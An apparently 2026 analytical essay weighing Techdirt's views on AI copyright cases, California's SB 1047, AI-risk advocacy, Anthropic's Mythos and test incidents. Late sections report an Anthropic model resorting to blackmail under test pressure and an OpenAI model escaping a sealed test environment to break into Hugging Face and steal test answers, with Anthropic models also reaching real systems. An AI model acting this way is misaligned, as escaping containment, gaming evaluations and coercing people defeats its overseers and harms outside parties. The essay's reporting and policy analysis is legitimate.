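Judge William Alsup, who in 2012 had ordered Google to name its paid commentators, issued one of the first big rulings on generative AI in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude, and Alsup ruled that the training was fair use. In his written testimony, Lee quotes Alsup's view that the technology was "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". Alsup also rejected the argument that machine-made books would hurt authors by crowding the market. According to Lawfare, he wrote that the Copyright Act does not exist "to protect authors against competition".

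Alsup ruled separately against Anthropic over the pirated books it had kept in a central library. He found that the company could have bought books but "preferred to steal them", to avoid what Dario Amodei had called a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) says the settlement won approval in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. The benchmark claim is misleading because the payment was for pirating books, and Alsup had already ruled that training on books could be fair use.

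Judge Vince Chhabria reached the same result for Meta that June, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but for very different reasons. He wrote that training on protected works without permission will likely be illegal "in most cases". The Mass Law Blog explains his theory of "market dilution", under which a model can harm authors, without copying a sentence of theirs, by flooding the market with works made in a tiny fraction of the time. Meta won because the authors who sued had not produced the evidence to prove such harm.

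In *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use*, an EFF article that Techdirt had reprinted a month earlier, Tori Noble dismissed this theory as one no court had ever endorsed. She doubted that fans of Julia Quinn, who writes the *Bridgerton* novels, would settle for any romance a model could produce. She is probably right about Quinn, but writers without a following are more exposed, as are people who sell stock photographs or background music, whose buyers often don't care who made the work.

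The first appeal court ruling came on 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a start-up, had built a search tool for lawyers using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries attached to court opinions in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the judges held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright protection, and that training a competitor to Westlaw on them was not fair use.

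Rightsholders have tried to apply this ruling broadly. Madigan (2026) does so for the Copyright Alliance, which represents them, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Mills reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. If other courts accept that reading, it will defeat Noble's argument that lost licence fees should not count as harm. But the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes, and Ross's product competed directly with the source of its data.

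The case also illustrates Techdirt's warning about competition, because a large company used copyright to keep out a small rival and won. The EFF had used the case as an example on the site well before the appeal. Ross had asked Westlaw for a licence, but Westlaw refused and sued, and the cost of the lawsuit put the start-up out of business.

The courts have given good support to Techdirt on whether training can be transformative, and to creators on piracy. They are divided on whether competition from AI output counts as harm, and the wider question of training on copyrighted work was still unsettled as of 5 November 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). None of these rulings decided whether an AI tool may ignore robots.txt when a user asks about a page. A related issue may come up soon, because Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October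 2026, accusing it of circumventing technical protections.

### Human readers and machines

Both disputes stem from a disagreement about whether software should have the same freedoms as people. Masnick wrote that the web's principle was "open, period", with no exception for technologies people dislike. One of his readers asked why a computer shouldn't be allowed to do what a human may. Another replied that being free to stand on a pavement doesn't make you free to park industrial machinery there. Heer wants people to be freer to reuse each other's work, but thinks the massive scale of AI training calls for different standards.

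Scale makes AI training and crawling different from a person reading. One person reads slowly, puts almost no load on a server and can write only so many books, so nobody had to worry much about how free reading would affect the author. Masnick partly accepts this, since he agrees that sites may block training bots, and he objects to crawlers that bring servers down. But he rejects the conclusion that AI companies have a general duty to ask permission or pay.

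His best reason is that medical researchers and archivists also copy millions of pages by machine, so a rule based on scale alone would stop them as well as Anthropic. The Third Circuit's approach could distinguish them from AI companies because it depends on the purpose of the copying, though it would still have left Ross without a business.

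## AI safety advocates on SB 1047 and the risks of AI

AI safety advocates want rules to stop advanced AI from causing disasters, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help or a system its makers can't control. In 2024 many of them backed California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The Center for AI Safety, a research and lobbying group run by Dan Hendrycks, was one of its three co-sponsors. Jess Miers, not Masnick, made Techdirt's case against the bill in a guest post that September.

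The bill's defenders were responding to critics other than Techdirt. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) criticizes investors, academics and the Chamber of Progress, where Miers used to work, but does not mention Techdirt. The blogger Scott Alexander, who sided with the bill's supporters, wrote about the political fight as a whole. The defenders' arguments cover many of the same provisions as Miers's, so readers can settle some of the disagreements by checking the bill's final text.

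### What the bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. They also included models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would set new thresholds for operations, but the cost thresholds would stay, adjusted for inflation.

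Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse
- be able to shut down the model and all copies under the developer's control
- write and follow a safety protocol, including tests for dangerous abilities, and publish a redacted copy

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm", and keep detailed records of the tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

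The bill's main legal duty was to take "reasonable care". If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

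### Who the bill covered

Miers wrote on Techdirt that Google's BERT was a covered model, and used it to show how many companies depend on adapting other people's models. BERT is a small language model from 2018. Earlier in the same post, she put the far larger GPT-3 at about 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of the bill's threshold of 10²⁶. BERT used even less. Companies adapting either model would have had no duties under the bill, because a "derivative" had to come from a covered model.

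She also expected better hardware to bring smaller companies under the bill within five to ten years. Cheaper hardware would let more companies afford 10²⁶ operations, but the bill would not cover that training once it cost less than $100 million. According to Brookings, lawmakers added the cost test for this reason.

Part of Miers's post describes an older version of the bill. She wrote that developers must decide before training whether they can make a "positive safety determination", and she criticized the vague phrase "hazardous capabilities". Neither phrase is in the final text. The California Legislature had apparently replaced the determination with a "limited duty exemption" by April 2024, and an Assembly committee later proposed removing the exemption too. But she correctly described the reasonable care standard and the audits starting in 2026, so she seems to have mixed two versions.

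Miers also wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model would have to repeat the safety assessment after every update. The bill placed that duty on "developers", meaning whoever first trained the model or fine-tuned it above the bill's limits. It did not apply to a start-up making ordinary adjustments to someone else's model.

### The objections that stand

Her complaint about vagueness is stronger. Brookings replies that reasonable care has hundreds of years of legal precedent and already applies to AI companies through ordinary negligence law. But there was no agreed standard yet for careful AI development, as courts have for careful driving. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later wrote Trump's original AI policy, made this point in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. One of the bill's critical harms involved a model giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack. Ball thought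 users could trick nearly any model of the time into doing that, depending on what a court considered precise.

The bill let courts consider how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Anthropic had asked for more certainty. As Ball read its proposal, the quality of a company's safety plan would largely have determined whether the company was liable, but lawmakers made the plan one factor among several.

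Brookings makes the bill sound milder than it was by claiming that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The California Legislature attached a condition of that kind to the main penalty, but not to court orders, which it listed separately. The attorney general could therefore probably have sought a court order over a developer's precautions before anything went wrong, which makes the uncertainty about reasonable care more serious.

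Miers argued that the bill would make companies less honest about testing. She thought tests work best in private, and that developers would avoid looking for flaws if each one might become evidence against them. She overstated how much they would have to report, because the bill covered only incidents that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. Careless testing would also count against a developer in court. Still, the annual compliance statement had to assess how the company's safety protocol might fail, and a lawyer would want to keep that assessment short.

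Her strongest objection concerns open models, which anyone can download and change. The original developer had to take reasonable care that modified copies didn't cause critical harm, including copies it couldn't control, which the shutdown duty didn't cover. Brookings accepts that this could make open releases harder, since people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. But it argues that negligence law might impose similar liability anyway.

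The bill's drafting made this harder to predict. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for a few dollars, the case supporters worried about most. Lawmakers probably didn't intend this exclusion, and a cautious developer would not have relied on it.

Miers also argued that code is protected speech, citing *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a court held that export controls on encryption code violated the First Amendment. Requiring developers to guard a model against theft hardly restricts anyone's speech, but banning a model's release is closer to banning publication, and a developer of open models could have made a serious case against such a ban. No court heard such a case because the bill never became law.

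### The veto

The bill passed the state Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. While Miers thought the bill would reach too many companies, Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also said it could give the public false confidence. Alexander, writing on his blog Astral Codex Ten, doubted that anyone really held this view and blamed the veto on the governor's wealthy allies. He relied partly on anonymous supporters of the bill, so his account of Newsom's motives deserves some caution.

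Alexander's account of which companies took which side is more useful. Miers had predicted that the bill would entrench the largest AI companies, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after lawmakers adopted many of the changes it proposed. The opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta is hard to reconcile with Masnick's 2023 argument that big companies welcome regulation, though companies can misjudge their interests or dislike a rule that hurts their rivals more.

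### Weiss-Blatt on AI panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, has attacked the fears behind bills like SB 1047 in guest posts on Techdirt. In *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, from April 2023, she complained that an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, offered no evidence that advanced language models posed an unprecedented threat to humanity. Three years later, in a documentary review titled *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, she accused the film of treating extreme predictions as one reasonable side of a debate.

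One interviewee in the film says that Anthropic's model learned to blackmail someone on its own. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers went through hundreds of prompts and put the model under strong pressure to get that result. Her correction is fair, but the result is still useful because testing a product under strain can reveal failures that normal use would rarely show. Her criticism is weaker when she introduces Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute on AI risk, as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction.

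Weiss-Blatt's best evidence concerns earlier warnings. The Center for AI Safety once proposed banning open models trained with more than 10²³ operations, which would have ruled out Meta's Llama 2. People have been downloading Llama 2 since 2023 without causing a catastrophe, so that limit was far too low. But SB 1047, which the same group later co-sponsored, did not have this flaw. Its threshold was a thousand times higher, and it did not ban open models.

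Weiss-Blatt also looks at funding. By her count, the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, has put $1.6 billion into groups concerned with AI catastrophe. The Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founder appears in the film, received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion". Viewers ought to know about that funding, but critics make the same kind of argument about Google's money and Techdirt. Masnick has spent years explaining why a sponsor doesn't make a writer wrong, and his reasoning applies equally to the people and groups Weiss-Blatt criticises.

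Safety groups do pay for attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that ControlAI's own recent YouTube videos had drawn about 8,000 views in total, while a single video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, said there was a "massive awareness gap" and that people now get their information from such creators. This explains why the group pays them, but a paid video can still be exaggerated.

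In 2023 leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that the organizers had not wanted to push a long list of possible interventions (quoted in CJR's *Q&A*, 2023). The signatories did not all agree on what the threat was or how to stop it. The statement therefore shows that many informed people were worried, but it provides little of the evidence Weiss-Blatt requested.

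Alexander addressed a related suspicion, that people warn about AI to make it sound impressive and help the companies selling it. He thought SB 1047 showed otherwise, because safety advocates had fought several of the largest AI companies over the bill. Hendrycks had also given up about $20 million of equity in an AI company after opponents called it a conflict of interest.

In December 2025 Weiss-Blatt wrote on Techdirt about Sam Kirchner, co-founder of a small protest group called Stop AI. He had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices because of threats. She blamed a movement that keeps telling frightened people they are about to die. Stop AI had already expelled Kirchner and warned the police. It had also sworn at Weiss-Blatt by name online. Her warning about rhetoric is reasonable, but Kirchner's behaviour has no bearing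 on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

### Masnick on Mythos and mandatory testing

Masnick's view of the danger is less settled than Weiss-Blatt's. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organizations, to let them fix their software. In June Masnick wrote that the limited release was either the greatest marketing hype ever, an appropriate level of caution, or "more likely: somewhere in between". People in the industry had told him Mythos was useful but "not magical".

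Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity*, apparently by Cathy Gellis, another of the site's writers, had expressed more alarm. It warned that dentists, hospitals and local governments would be left with old software that nobody would repair in time. A reader objected that this was the kind of doomerism Techdirt had warned against. The author replied that she didn't think the site had ever claimed AI had no downsides.

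The evidence since then supports taking the danger seriously. A ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished describes a Microsoft meeting in May at which an engineer asked whether Mythos had lived up to the hype. A manager said yes. In April alone, it had found 90 critical bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier partly supported the sceptics. He wrote that a model OpenAI had already released was comparable, and that another company had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models, but he still called the truth "scary". So Anthropic may have exaggerated its lead, but the danger was real and not limited to one company's product.

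Miers argued in 2024 that larger models might make AI safer because they make fewer mistakes. Mythos is a problem for that argument because the same ability to find flaws can be used to fix or exploit them.

Mandatory testing came up again in July 2026, when AI companies signed a letter defending open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on such models but wanted tighter controls on chip exports to authoritarian governments, a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

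Techdirt (2026) replied on 29 July in a post almost certainly by Masnick, since its author refers to his own writing on local models and the open web. He accepted that safety testing was important, but thought a legal requirement could turn into box-checking that only the largest companies could afford. He asked why Amodei needed a crackdown on distillation if tests would catch dangerous models no matter how they were built. He accused Anthropic of treating "crying wolf" as a marketing strategy, but allowed that its warnings might contain some truth.

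His point about cost depends on which models must be tested. SB 1047 exempted any model that cost less than $100 million in computing, and a testing law could do the same. His point about distillation is valid but limited, since tests cover only the models that developers submit. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei said that testing would have to be global to work and would need China's government to take part. Until China does, Amodei has a security reason for wanting to slow Chinese developers down, though doing so would also protect his company from cheaper competitors.

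### Models that broke out of their tests

That July OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test in an environment meant to be sealed. The model got onto the internet and broke into another company to steal the test answers, as Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe. The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had also entered real systems during tests.

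Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, a post from early August, disputes that these models went "rogue". It argues that they did "literally what they were asked to do", which was to reach a goal by any means necessary. Anthropic had told its models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error meant that it wasn't, so the post argues that their mistake was reasonable.

Techdirt's explanation is less reassuring than it seems. Safety advocates worry that a capable system, even one that never rebels, will pursue an ordinary goal in a way its makers didn't intend, which is a fair description of what happened at OpenAI. One reader of the post asked who had told the software to use any means necessary. If nobody had, the model adopted that approach without being told to. However, the post notes that there was little real damage, and stealing test answers is far less serious than causing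 extinction.

The break-ins also count against Miers's claim that testing works best in private. These tests were private, and Anthropic found its own cases only after OpenAI's became known. Whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-ins is less clear. Its security rules mostly covered keeping intruders away from a model, and lawyers could have argued for months over whether breaking into Hugging Face "demonstrably" raised the risk of mass casualties.

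Politicians and companies have moved towards the safety advocates' position. In December 2024 Weiss-Blatt wrote that the incoming Trump administration seemed less inclined to listen to predictions of doom. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that by 2026 the administration was reviving the pre-release government reviews its own officials had mocked. After the Hugging Face break-in, the AI safety writer Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #179 Part 2* that Sam Altman was open to mandatory testing before release and thought independent federal audits made "a lot of sense". Altman's company had opposed SB 1047, which would have required audits. A safety advocate would say the evidence had changed Altman's mind, while Masnick could reply that Altman had wanted a federal licensing scheme since 2023.

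Techdirt's defence of open models was stronger by the end of the summer. The programmer who blogs as antirez believes AI may soon be very dangerous, but ranks open models as the least of the risks. He expects the first serious accident inside a leading AI company, while staff are testing something new.
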